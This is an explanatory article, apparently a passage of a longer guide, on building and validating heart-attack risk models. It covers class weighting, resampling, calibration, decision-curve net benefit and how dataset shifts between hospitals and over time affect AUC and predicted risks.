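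*Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the same rule from the benefit of treating a sick patient and the harm of treating a healthy one, and notes that the ratio between them is typically subjective. A patient who dreads invasive tests can reasonably want a higher threshold than one who dreads dying in his sleep. This is a practical reason to prefer a model that reports a calibrated probability, since the same model can be used with either threshold.

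### Putting the costs into training

The alternative is to build the costs into the loss. The practitioner multiplies the loss of every patient with y = 1 by a weight w, so that errors on heart attacks count w times as much. Let p now be the true risk in a group of similar patients and s the score that the model gives them. Their average weighted log loss is

−w × p × log s − (1 − p) × log(1 − s),

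and it is smallest at

s = wp/(wp + 1 − p).

Weighting multiplies the odds of a heart attack by w. With w = 99, the scores become:

| True risk | Score after weighted training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 2% | 67% |
| 12% | 93% |
| 50% | 99% |

A cut-off of 50% on these scores selects the same patients as a cut-off of 1% on the true risks, so the two methods would lead to the same decisions if both models learned perfectly. A practitioner who trained with w = 99 and also lowered the cut-off to 1% would mistakenly make the same adjustment twice, and would test everyone with a true risk above about one in 10,000.

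Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, checked whether real neural networks distort their scores in this way. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in a set of 112,120 chest X-rays, with positive cases weighted equally, 9 times as heavily or 99 times as heavily. Only the equally weighted scores matched the observed pneumonia rates, and the other two departed from them almost exactly as the formula predicts. The distortion can therefore be undone, by converting each score s back to

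p = s/(s + w(1 − s)).

Developers sometimes treat weighted scores as probabilities, even though weighting distorts them. *MultiSense-Pneumo* (2026) describes a pneumonia-screening system whose sound-based classifier uses a weight equal to the ratio of negatives to positives, plus a further 3-to-1 weight for pneumonia. The paper defines the classifier's output as the probability of pneumonia. Without a correction, such an output will be much too high.

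### "Misaligned by Design"

If the two methods agree under perfect learning, the choice between them depends on which one learns more from limited data. Autor, Caplin and colleagues tested this in *Misaligned by Design*, a November 2025 working paper, and found that models did better without weighting, even though weighting trains a model on the objective it will be judged by.

Their main task was diagnosis from 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding. In separate experiments, they made one disease count 99 times as much as any other class. They also ran two tests on everyday photographs, giving extra weight to cats in a set with 10 classes and to maple trees in a set with 100. For each task, they trained one model with the weights and another without, then converted the second model's predictions using the formula above, extended to many classes. They scored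 both models on the weighted loss, which the first model had been trained to minimize. Each figure below is an average of five training runs.

| Emphasized class | Weighted training | Unweighted, then adjusted | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (a hazy area in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
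| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

In every row except infiltration, the worst of the five adjusted runs beat the best of the five weighted runs. The effect on classifications was smaller. A weighted score for correct classifications improved by 5.8% for pneumonia and 2.3% for collapsed lung, and did not change on average for the other two diseases.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two effects of a loss function. It determines which score the model should give once it has some idea of the risk (choosing), and how much the loss falls when the model gets better at telling patients apart (learning). Weights of 99 to 1 lead to the right choice of score, but they push most scores close to 100%, where further learning changes the loss very little.

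Suppose half the patients in a group have a 10% risk and the other half have a 50% risk. A model that can't tell them apart gives everyone a risk of 30%. Learning to separate them lowers the ordinary log loss by 0.102 per patient. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled to add up to 2, the loss falls by only 0.008. Training repeatedly adjusts the model in whichever direction lowers the loss, so a flatter loss provides a weaker signal for separating the two halves.

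At low risks, however, separating patients at 0.5% from patients at 1.5% lowers both losses by about the same amount, 0.001. Weighting therefore makes little difference to the learning that directly affects the decisions of a practitioner with a 1% threshold. It makes the loss less sensitive to differences in risk among patients she would test anyway, though what a network learns from those patients may also improve its predictions for the rest.

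A more familiar explanation is statistical noise. Pneumonia appears in only 0.3% of the training images, fewer than 200, but with 99-to-1 weights those images carry 23% of the total weight. Quirks of a few X-rays can then strongly affect the whole model. Autor and colleagues consider a related argument, that unweighted estimates are generally more precise, and reject it as incomplete because unweighted training did worse when they left out the adjustment. That reply is not convincing, because without the adjustment the unweighted scores are on the wrong scale for a weighted loss and would do badly however much the model had learned.

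The study is also a limited guide to predicting heart attacks. The researchers took each run's best result on the test images, which overstates the performance of both methods, and the test set had only about 55 cases of pneumonia. More importantly, the tasks in the table had at least ten possible answers, while the practitioner's question has two. In related work on pneumonia as a yes-or-no question, three of the same researchers found effects that were statistically significant but economically small. She would therefore probably lose only a modest amount by weighting.

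### When weighting might win

The case for weighting is strongest when the family of functions is too simple to fit every patient well. A short scoring rule that doctors can add up by hand will misestimate risk for some patients, and the weights affect which ones. In an ordinary logistic regression, a patient with a 50% risk counts about 25 times as much in the fit as a patient with a 1% risk. With w = 99, the two count equally. If the threshold is 1%, it makes sense to use the rule's limited flexibility to fit patients whose risk is near 1%.

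*Thumb on the Scale* (2025) analyzes weighting theoretically in a network where only the last layer is retrained. Judged by the error rates within each class, weighting does much better when the two classes overlap a good deal and worse when they are far apart. Autor and colleagues suggest that weighting might also do better where the early stages of learning are very easy, because in their theory the weighted loss falls faster at extreme probabilities. The two conditions are not obviously compatible, and neither has been tested on heart attacks.

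Another reason to weight the classes is convenience. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) notes that 0.5 is often a suitable cut-off after weighting, so analysts don't need to estimate one. In its example on drugs that injure the liver, weighting left overall accuracy at 0.70 and raised the average accuracy across classes from 0.65 to 0.66. Accuracy rose in the rarest class but fell in another. Analysts who can calculate a threshold from the relative harm of each kind of error gain little from this convenience.

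The harm of an error can also differ between patients with the same outcome, since a missed heart attack may take more years of life from a 40-year-old than from a 90-year-old. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes training that weights each case by the harm of misclassifying it. But if that harm depends on something in the record, such as age, the practitioner can get the same decisions from an unweighted model by calculating a separate threshold for each patient.

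Unweighted training is the better default, because the same model still works if the acceptable trade-off between missed heart attacks and false alarms changes. But it requires the small probabilities to be accurate, and checking them takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 2%, chance alone could produce from about 11 to 29 heart attacks.

### Resampling the rare outcome

Heart attacks are rare among emergency patients, so a model that predicts "no heart attack" for everyone can be 98% accurate. Many developers address this by balancing the two classes in the training data instead of changing the loss. Random oversampling duplicates positive patients, random undersampling discards negative ones, and SMOTE creates synthetic positives by interpolating between real ones.

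*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) compared oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE with training on the original data, using ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Each method balanced the classes one to one. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE, and the Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080.

One of the datasets covers 4,407 Danish patients with new chest pain, of whom 11.1% had obstructive coronary disease on catheterization. These are the results for a logistic regression:

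| Training data | AUC | Brier score | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.76 | 0.089 | 0.05 |
| Oversampled | 0.76 | 0.201 | −2.08 |
| Undersampled | 0.75 | 0.212 | −2.12 |
| SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.198 | −2.05 |

The calibration intercept should be 0, and a negative value means that the predicted risks are too high. Its size here is explained by balancing the data, which raises the share of positives from 11.1% to 50% and so multiplies the odds by 8. The natural logarithm of 8 is 2.08. Balancing these data has the same effect as training with w = 8, and a patient with a true risk of 2% gets a predicted risk of 14%.

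Since the shift is predictable, the worse Brier scores do not show that the resampled models learned less. The AUCs barely changed, which is better evidence that resampling did not help. The only clear exception was a model of low blood sugar in intensive care. Undersampling raised its AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but worsened its Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118 and lowered the area under its precision-recall curve.

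Resampling multiplies the odds of the outcome by a known factor, so a developer who has already resampled can often correct the predictions by dividing the predicted odds by that factor. This may not be enough for complicated models. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully remove the error. Andersen and colleagues did not compare correction methods, and they tested only one-to-one balancing, so milder ratios might do less harm. They advise training on the original data and moving the risk threshold.

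### Comparing models at the chosen threshold

The practitioner may end up with several candidates, including weighted and unweighted versions of the same model. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, most of which she would never use. *Decision curve analysis* gives an example from prostate cancer in which one model had a higher AUC than another (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, and a doctor could not tell from those two facts which model to use.

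Decision-curve analysis, introduced in 2006, answers with a single quantity called net benefit. At a threshold t, it is

(true positives)/n − (false positives)/n × t/(1 − t).

The last factor is the cost ratio implied by the threshold. At 2% it is 1/49, so 49 needless tests cancel out one heart attack found. In this invented example, 20 of 1,000 patients are having a heart attack:

| Strategy at a 2% threshold | Patients tested | Heart attacks among them | Net benefit per 1,000 |
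|---|---|---|---|
| Test nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test everybody | 1,000 | 20 | 0 |
| Model A | 300 | 18 | 12.2 |
| Model B | 700 | 20 | 6.1 |
| Model B, recalibrated | 280 | 19 | 13.7 |

Using Model A is as beneficial as finding 12.2 heart attacks with no unnecessary tests. Model B ranks patients by risk more accurately, but its predicted risks are too high, so using a 2% risk threshold would lead to far too many people being tested. Model B is the best choice once it is recalibrated.

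A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds and plots each model against testing everybody and testing nobody. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) treats those two strategies as a basic sanity check, since a hospital can follow either without a model. The range should cover only thresholds that a reasonable doctor or patient might choose, because a model's advantage at a 30% threshold is irrelevant to someone deciding at 2%.

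Net benefit does not show why a model does badly, so it works best alongside other measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32 measures and recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and the distribution of predicted risks among patients with and without the outcome. Some researchers now train models to maximize net benefit directly, as in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026). This brings the relative harms of missed cases and false alarms back into training, so these models also need to be compared with an unweighted model that uses an adjusted threshold.

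The calculation also needs an outcome for every patient, whether or not the model would send them for testing. In the Nightingale data, 32.7% of catheterized visits led to a stent or bypass. At a 2% threshold, testing everybody in that group has a net benefit of 313 per 1,000, and a perfect model could reach only 327. Nearly any model will look unnecessary there, because doctors have already removed the low-risk patients it could have spared a test.

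## What goes wrong when the patients change

The practitioner has so far judged her model on patients from the same source as its training data, the past distribution P. She will use it on patients from Q. There are two ways to write the probability that a patient has features x and outcome y:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y).

Here P(x) describes who comes to the emergency department, and P(y | x) is each kind of patient's risk of a heart attack. P(y) is the prevalence, the share of patients who are having a heart attack, and P(x | y) describes what patients with and without a heart attack look like. Different kinds of dataset shift change different factors in these products.

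In a feature shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not. Suppose ambulance crews start taking patients with abnormal ECGs straight to a cardiac centre across town. The emergency department then sees fewer abnormal ECGs, but a patient with a given ECG has the same risk as before. (This holds only if the crews go by the ECG alone. If they also divert the patients who look grey, the risk among the remaining patients changes too.)

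In a prevalence shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not. For example, a pandemic might bring in many anxious people who look just like the hospital's usual patients with harmless chest pain, so heart attacks make up a smaller share of visits. A virus that itself causes chest tightness would not produce a pure prevalence shift, because it would also change what patients without a heart attack look like.

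A relation shift is a change in P(y | x) that prevalence alone cannot explain. For example, if the laboratory switches to a new troponin test, a reading of 10 ng/L may no longer indicate the same risk of a heart attack.

In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) use the standard terms covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift. They define concept shift as any change in P(y | x). Under this definition, a prevalence shift is also a concept shift, because the risk at every x falls when heart attacks become rarer.

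### The same fall in heart attacks, with different effects

Suppose the model's only feature is whether the ECG is abnormal, and its training data has 1,000 patients. Of the 200 with an abnormal ECG, 80 are having a heart attack, as are 20 of the 800 with a normal ECG. The model therefore predicts a risk of 40% for an abnormal ECG and 2.5% for a normal one. Heart attacks then fall from 100 to 40 per 1,000 patients, either because ambulances take patients with abnormal ECGs to other hospitals or because more anxious, low-risk patients come in.

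| Per 1,000 patients | Training data | After a feature shift | After a prevalence shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal ECGs | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Heart attacks | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Heart attacks among abnormal ECGs | 80 (40%) | 16 (40%) | 32 (20%) |
| Heart attacks among normal ECGs | 20 (2.5%) | 24 (2.5%) | 8 (1.0%) |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

After the feature shift, both predicted risks are still correct, but the AUC is lower because most of the remaining heart attacks are in patients with normal ECGs, whom the model can't tell apart. After the prevalence shift, the AUC is unchanged, but both predicted risks are at least twice as high as they should be. A practitioner who checked only the AUC would therefore discard the model after the feature shift and fail to correct its predicted risks after the prevalence shift.

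The AUC compares the scores of patients with and without the outcome, so it depends on P(x | y), which a prevalence shift doesn't change. Calibration compares predicted risks with P(y | x), which a feature shift doesn't change.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves both results and argues that the direction of cause and effect determines which shift to expect. The premise is that a different mix of patients changes how common the causes are, without changing how causes produce their effects. A heart attack causes chest pain and an abnormal ECG, so for a model that diagnoses a present heart attack from these signs, a new mix of patients means a prevalence shift. Age and cholesterol help to cause future heart attacks, so for a model that predicts those, it means a feature shift.

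The practitioner's model uses both kinds of feature. Age and diabetes precede the heart attack, while ECG changes result from it, so she can't count on either measure to hold. Even for a purely prognostic model, the guarantee applies only if the predicted risk is correct for every set of feature values and the new patients resemble some of the old ones. A model that overestimates risk in the young and underestimates it in the old can be right on average, but it will overestimate the average risk if a university opens nearby and more of the patients are young.

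To test the theory, van Amsterdam compared original and later AUCs in 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no usable calibration figures. The theory also implies that if a model's AUC and calibration both hold up at a new hospital, the most likely reason is that the new patients were too similar to the old ones to test the model.

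### When heart attacks become rarer

Suppose the model's alarm has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and prevalence falls from 20% to 3%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 20% prevalence | 3% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 200 | 30 |
| True alarms | 180 | 27 |
| False alarms | 80 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 69% | 22% |
| Heart attacks among patients without an alarm | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 3 of 876 (0.3%) |

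The model still separates patients with heart attacks from those without as well as before, but nearly four in five alarms are now false. Staff who had learned to trust the alarm might reasonably start to ignore it. Patients who don't trigger an alarm are now even less likely to be having a heart attack.

If only the prevalence has changed, the practitioner can correct the predicted risks without refitting anything. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a heart attack for a patient with features x are

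P(y = 1)/P(y = 0) × P(x | y = 1)/P(x | y = 0).

If only the prevalence of heart attacks changes, the model's odds can be corrected by multiplying them by the new prevalence odds and dividing by the old ones. When prevalence falls from 20% to 3%, the correction factor is (0.03/0.97)/(0.20/0.80), or about 0.124. A stated risk of 30% means odds of 0.429. Multiplying by 0.124 gives odds of 0.053, which is a risk of about 5%.

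The correction keeps patients in the same order of risk but changes who gets tested at a given threshold. An uncorrected prediction of 2% corresponds to an actual risk of 0.25%, so a doctor who used a 2% threshold would order tests for patients with an eighth of the risk she meant to act on. To test at an actual risk of 2%, she would have to raise the threshold on the uncorrected predictions to 14%.

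*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction of this form to EchoNext-Mini, a real model that reads ECGs for signs of structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve or a weak pumping chamber. The model was trained on data from a New York hospital. Otabor and colleagues ran it on 45,878 patients in MIMIC-IV, a public database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its average predicted risk of aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve) was 40%, but only 5.1% of the patients had it. Adding the log-odds of the condition's prevalence in the training data brought the average predicted risk to within a percentage point of the observed rate.

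The model also overestimated the same risk on its own New York test set, where it predicted 34% and the true rate was 5.3%, so the move to Boston had not caused the error. Its scores looked as if every condition affected half of all patients, which is the distortion that weighting or resampling produces.

Low prevalence also makes calibration errors harder to detect. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Reply*, defend a study of ECG screening that did not report calibration. They say the estimates would have been too imprecise to be informative, because only 32 people in their cohort (0.054%) had the condition. A hospital where heart attacks have become rare therefore has fewer cases for checking recalibration, even though it needs recalibration more.

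### When the cases themselves look different

The odds correction assumes that P(x | y) stays fixed, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where disease is rare. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, by contrast, advises readers to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for all practical purposes.

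A model's sensitivity to heart attacks could easily change with the patients. Suppose a publicity campaign persuades people to come in within half an hour of their first chest pain. Some will arrive before their troponin has risen, so sensitivity falls to 60%, while specificity stays at 90%. Many more people with harmless pain also come, so prevalence falls to 3%, as before. Among 1,000 patients, the alarm now catches 18 of the 30 heart attacks. Of the 885 patients without an alarm, 12 are having a heart attack, a risk of 1.4%. The odds correction still gives these patients a risk of 0.3%, because it uses the old sensitivity. This underestimate is dangerous because these are the patients whom staff are most likely to send home.

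A change in patients can also lower the AUC. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization of occlusion myocardial infarction* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.83 at an outside hospital in São Paulo. The model's AUC was 0.96 for distinguishing blocked arteries with ST elevation from controls, and 0.82 for those without ST elevation. If both comparisons used the same controls, the overall AUC is the average of these two, weighted by the share of cases of each type, so fewer than one case in eight had ST elevation. The same model would score 0.89 at a hospital where half the cases had it.

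A study of intensive-care patients lets us check how far prevalence explains a real model's errors. In *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to MIMIC-IV patients who had sepsis and heart-muscle damage without an acute coronary syndrome. They then tested it on patients from MIMIC-III, an older database from the same Boston hospital, and on patients in Nanjing. Deaths were rarer in both groups than among the development patients, and the model overestimated risk in both, even after an adjustment derived from the development data.

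| | Development | MIMIC-III | Nanjing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 34.5% | 29.2% | 23.9% |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Odds multiplier implied by the death rate | – | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Odds multiplier implied by the remaining error | – | 0.83 | 0.33 |

(The multipliers are calculated from the paper's death rates and calibration intercepts.)

The lower death rate accounts for roughly all of the remaining overestimate in the older Boston data, where the AUC held steady, but only about half of it in Nanjing, where the AUC fell. The Nanjing patients had much worse organ failure scores than the development group (a median of 8 against 4), yet a smaller share of them died. Either the score meant something different there or the hospital's care was different. The 0.33 is approximate because there were only 67 deaths, but the odds correction alone would have left these patients' predicted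 risks too high.

### A new test under the same name

*Impact of switching high-sensitivity cardiac troponin assays on risk stratification* (2026) describes a relation shift caused by a change of laboratory test. The hospitals replaced a test for troponin I with one for troponin T, a related protein, but kept the cut-off for low risk at 5 ng/L. Before the change, 57.3% of 13,146 patients were below the cut-off on arrival, compared with 17.6% of 12,703 afterwards. The share of patients who went home after a single measurement fell from 47% to 30%.

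The local population's heart health had presumably not changed, but a model that had learned to treat a reading above 5 ng/L as a warning would have gone from flagging 43% of patients to flagging 82%. There is no general rule for how such a change affects AUC or calibration. If every patient has the new test, ranking by troponin alone may work as well as before. The ranking is more likely to get worse when the model combines troponin with other features, because its weights were learned on the old scale, or when some patients have one test and some the other.

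In High-STEACS, a more sensitive test also raised the number of heart attacks found, but the evidence from other hospitals is mixed. In Swedish coronary units, *Sex-specific effects of implementing a high-sensitivity troponin I assay* found that recorded heart attacks rose by 11.5% in women and 9.8% in men after the switch to a more sensitive test, but the association disappeared after adjustment for other differences. *Widespread Introduction of a High-Sensitivity Troponin Assay* compared about 63,000 patients before such a switch with 61,000 after it and found no increase in diagnoses.

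### Frequent and infrequent users of care

*Measuring the Stability of EHR- and EKG-based Predictive Models* (Miller, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, 2018) is an early study of which kind of data still predicts well when the patients change. The researchers tried to predict whether emergency patients who had a troponin test would have a result of at least 0.04 ng/mL within seven days. They divided the patients into frequent users of the hospital network, who had made more than eight visits to any department in the previous year, and infrequent users, who had made eight or fewer.

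| | Infrequent users | Frequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Validation patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test patients | 2,298 | 4,491 |
| Raised troponin in the test set | 12.0% | 21.0% |
| Average age in the test set | 58.2 | 63.5 |
| Women in the test set | 44% | 56% |

They trained two models on each group. One was a gradient-boosting model that used the past year's medical records, coded as the presence or absence of 2,372 diagnoses and drugs. The other was a neural network that used three leads of the ECG from the start of the visit. They then tested each model on both groups.

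The performance of the models based on records depended on which patients supplied the training data. The model trained on frequent users did significantly better than the one trained on infrequent users when predicting for frequent users, but slightly worse when predicting for infrequent users. For the ECG models, the choice of training group made little difference.

Miller and colleagues proposed two measures to explain such gaps, one for each way of splitting the distribution. Covariate stability compares the two groups' scores among patients with the same outcome. It is the largest difference between the groups' cumulative score distributions, calculated separately for patients with raised and normal troponin, and a small value means the scores are similar. Predictive stability compares the two groups' rates of raised troponin among patients with the same score.

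The ECG models had much better covariate stability. Predictive stability was similar for both kinds of model, with average differences of roughly 5 to 8 percentage points, and in the detailed results the ECG models were slightly worse. Miller and colleagues suggest that the two groups' physiology may differ a little, but a difference in prevalence is a simpler explanation. If patients with the same outcome get the same scores in both groups, but raised troponin is more common in one, the same score means a higher risk in that group. For example, a score that corresponds to a 10% risk when prevalence is 12% corresponds to an 18% risk when prevalence is 21%, a difference of 8 points.

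The researchers attribute the weakness of medical records to a familiar problem, that records reflect people's habits as well as their health. The result fits this explanation well, but the comparison was an especially hard test for records. The researchers split patients by number of visits, and each visit can add diagnoses and drugs to a patient's record, so the two groups were almost certain to have different records. Both groups also came from one hospital network. Splitting patients by hospital or by brand of ECG machine would have been a harder test for the ECG.

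### Whether ECG models survive a change of hospital

Later studies have made that harder comparison, with mixed results. In *Data distribution impacts the performance and generalisability of contrastive learning-based foundation models* (Khattak, Patlatzoglou and colleagues, 2025), the worst failure came from a model pretrained on more than five million ECGs from two US centres, Brazil and Shanghai. The researchers then trained a small network to predict patients' sex from the model's output, using patients from one US hospital. The network's AUC was 0.598 in Brazil and 0.652 in Shanghai. Sex is a useful target here because hospitals hardly differ in how they record it.

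The pretraining method seems to be responsible. The model learned by matching two ECGs from the same patient and telling them apart from other patients' ECGs. When those other patients come from different hospitals, the model can easily tell them apart by the quirks of each hospital's equipment, so it learns those quirks. Plots of its output formed clusters by hospital, which appeared to follow the type of machine more than the patients' ethnicity. Khattak and colleagues then drew each batch of training ECGs from a single hospital system. The AUC rose to 0.927 in Brazil and 0.935 in Shanghai, so the ECGs already contained information that was useful across hospitals, but the first model had mixed it with information about machines.

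Other models have lost less performance when tested at new institutions. EchoNext-Mini's AUC for any structural heart disease was 0.820 in New York and 0.790 in Boston. Its AUC did not change for a leaking mitral valve but fell from 0.859 to 0.783 for aortic stenosis. *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* (2025) reports comparable performance in suburban practices and in hospitals abroad, although each institution used different ECG machines. A 2026 review, *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence*, describes the losses between institutions as substantial but variable.

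A model's AUC can fall when the mix of patients changes, even if every ECG is recorded perfectly. In Boston, EchoNext-Mini's AUC was 0.773 in patients under 65 and 0.732 in those aged 80 or over, both lower than the 0.790 for all patients. Part of the overall AUC comes from ranking old patients above young ones, which is easy and doesn't help a clinic that sees only old patients.

The 2018 finding therefore holds only in a narrower form. Differences in how people use health care affect an ECG less than they affect a medical record, but ECGs also differ from machine to machine, and a developer has to check for that separately.

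### Changes over the years at one hospital

The patients can also change over time while a model stays at the same hospital. Fernández-Narro and colleagues studied 239,246 adult admissions in MIMIC-IV between 2008 and 2019. For each year, they trained models to predict death in hospital from personal details and codes for diagnoses and procedures, and tested them on every other year. Models did best when the training and test years both fell before or both fell after a break around 2014 or 2015, when US hospitals switched from the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9) to the tenth.

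The new edition has about 68,000 codes, up from 13,000. The researchers had grouped both sets into the same broad chapters, which should have removed most of the difference, but some chapters still became more common and others, such as "Diseases of the circulatory system", less common. This was a feature shift. They also found a relation shift, because the link between some chapters and death changed. There was no prevalence shift, because the death rate stayed about the same (2.9% overall).

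The change of codes is a plausible but unproven cause. The database blurs admission dates to protect privacy, so a patient's admission year can be off by one in either direction. The statistical test compares two ways of dividing the same twelve years into two groups, so any lasting change in the middle of the period could have produced the match.

Data from an emergency department in Perth, Australia, show drift more clearly. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict whether a patient would be admitted, using what the triage nurse knew. They then ran it, unchanged, on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

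| | 2016–2017 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.012 | 0.047 |
| Average daily error in beds needed | 0.04 | 7.42 |

(Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates.)

The AUC rose slightly while the predicted probabilities became less accurate. At about 208 visits a day, an error of 7.42 beds means that the average predicted risk was wrong by about 3.6 percentage points. The worst quarter was the first of 2022, during Western Australia's first major wave of COVID-19. Some of the contrast with the early years may arise because the researchers built the model on data from those years, which could make its early results look better.

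Williams and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to changes in the features. The mix of presenting complaints changed most, and patients also returned to the department sooner. But a feature shift alone can't make a model miscalibrated if its predicted risks are right for every kind of patient. Either the model was already wrong for some kinds of patient who later became more common, or the relation between features and admission had changed. The relation could change if, for example, doctors decide differently whom to admit when the wards are full. The overall admission rate stayed between 28% and 33%, so a hospital that monitored only that rate and the AUC would have noticed little.

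### What a blank field means

Much of a medical record is blank, and the blanks are informative. When a patient has no troponin result, it is usually because the doctor was not worried about the patient's heart. A model can learn that a blank means low risk, and this will be true at the hospital where it was trained. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out troponin and ECG results from the visit for this reason, but many developers include them.

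The meaning of a missing troponin result depends on how doctors decide whom to test. Hodgson, Kunze and colleagues (2022), in *Adoption of High-sensitivity Troponin Testing and Emergency Physician Ordering Behavior*, studied 9,477 visits to one emergency department. Doctors ordered troponin in 28.3% of visits before the department adopted a high-sensitivity test and in 22% afterwards. Ordering fell by 10.9 percentage points among admitted patients and by 3.6 points among those sent home.

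Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients are having a heart attack. At first, doctors order troponin for 280 patients, including 19 of the 20, so a patient without a result has a risk of 1 in 720, or 0.14%. Later they order it for 220 patients, including 15 of the 20, and the risk without a result rises to 5 in 780, or 0.64%, more than four times as high. A model trained on the earlier patients could therefore underestimate the risk of later patients without a result. The 19 and the 15 are invented, and Hodgson and colleagues do not report that doctors missed anything. At a hospital where nurses order troponin for everyone with chest pain, patients would have a result even if nobody was especially worried about them, and the model would overestimate their risk.

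Statistically, this is a relation shift, because the same inputs now carry a different risk, but it can happen even if the patients and laboratory equipment don't change. *Validation is not enough* (2026) classifies it as "workflow-induced drift" and tracks the share of missing inputs as one warning sign.

Blanks are harder to notice when the database turns them into ordinary values. In the Perth data, patients with no earlier visit on record were listed as having last visited three years ago. A hospital with a new records system would have that value for nearly everybody. Lists of past diagnoses have the same problem because they record blanks as 0. *Clinical Outcomes, Healthcare Utilization, and Cost* (2025) compared emergency patients with possible acute coronary syndrome at six US hospitals before and after a change of troponin protocol. Recorded obesity rose from 36.2% to 42.0% and recorded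 high blood fats fell from 45.9% to 40.4%, while age and sex stayed the same. The patients may have been different, or staff may have filled in the form differently, but the model's predictions would change in the same way in either case.

Blank fields can also distort a model's test results. EchoNext's developers counted an ungraded heart valve as healthy. Doctors who checked 50 charts for each condition found at most one error, because staff at their hospitals nearly always filled in the field. In Boston, staff usually left two of the fields blank. When blanks were counted as healthy there, the model's AUC for a leaking aortic valve was 0.730, but among patients with a recorded grade it was 0.634. For fluid around the heart, the figures were 0.765 and 0.680. Otabor and colleagues treat each pair as bounds. Ungraded patients with low model scores raise the higher figure, while the lower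 figure includes only patients whom someone had a reason to examine closely.

Some values are missing because of the patient's condition rather than the staff's habits. An ECG machine often can't measure the PR interval (the delay between the electrical signals of the heart's upper and lower chambers) in patients with atrial fibrillation, because their upper chambers have no regular beat. That field was blank for 15.3% of the Boston patients and 11.2% of the New York patients, and a blank there should mean much the same in both cities.

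## Training and updating a model for an unknown patient mix

The prevalence correction works only if the practitioner knows what has changed, and she usually doesn't when she trains her model. She may have records of the future patients but no outcomes, only a rough idea of which populations the model might serve, or data from several hospitals that all differ from the one where she plans to use it. Her options depend on which of these she has.

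### Features of future patients, but no outcomes

A hospital across town plans to adopt the model and sends her the features of its recent patients, without outcomes. She wants a small average loss on these patients, who come from Q, but all her labelled patients come from P. If loss(x) is the model's average loss among patients with features x, then

Σ q(x) · loss(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x),

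where p(x) and q(x) are the shares of past and future patients with those features. She wants to minimize the left side. She can estimate the right side from past patients by multiplying each patient's loss by q(x)/p(x), which statisticians call importance weighting. The method assumes that loss(x) is the same in both places, so it suits a feature shift but not a prevalence or relation shift.

In the earlier example, where ambulances take patients with abnormal ECGs elsewhere, the share of abnormal ECGs fell from 20% to 4%. A past patient with an abnormal ECG therefore gets a weight of 0.04/0.20 = 0.2, and one with a normal ECG gets 0.96/0.80 = 1.2. Refitting with these weights would not change the predictions, because the model already estimates a separate risk for each type of patient and those risks stayed the same. Weighting changes the fit only when a model is too simple to match the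 risk of every type of patient, so that fitting some types better means fitting others worse. Weighting is also useful for testing. The weighted AUC on past patients would be 0.69, so the fall from 0.83 could be detected before anyone used the model.

With thousands of features, she can't count the patients of each type, but she can train a second model to tell future patients from past ones. If the two samples are the same size, the model's predicted odds that a patient with features x is from the future sample are an estimate of q(x)/p(x).

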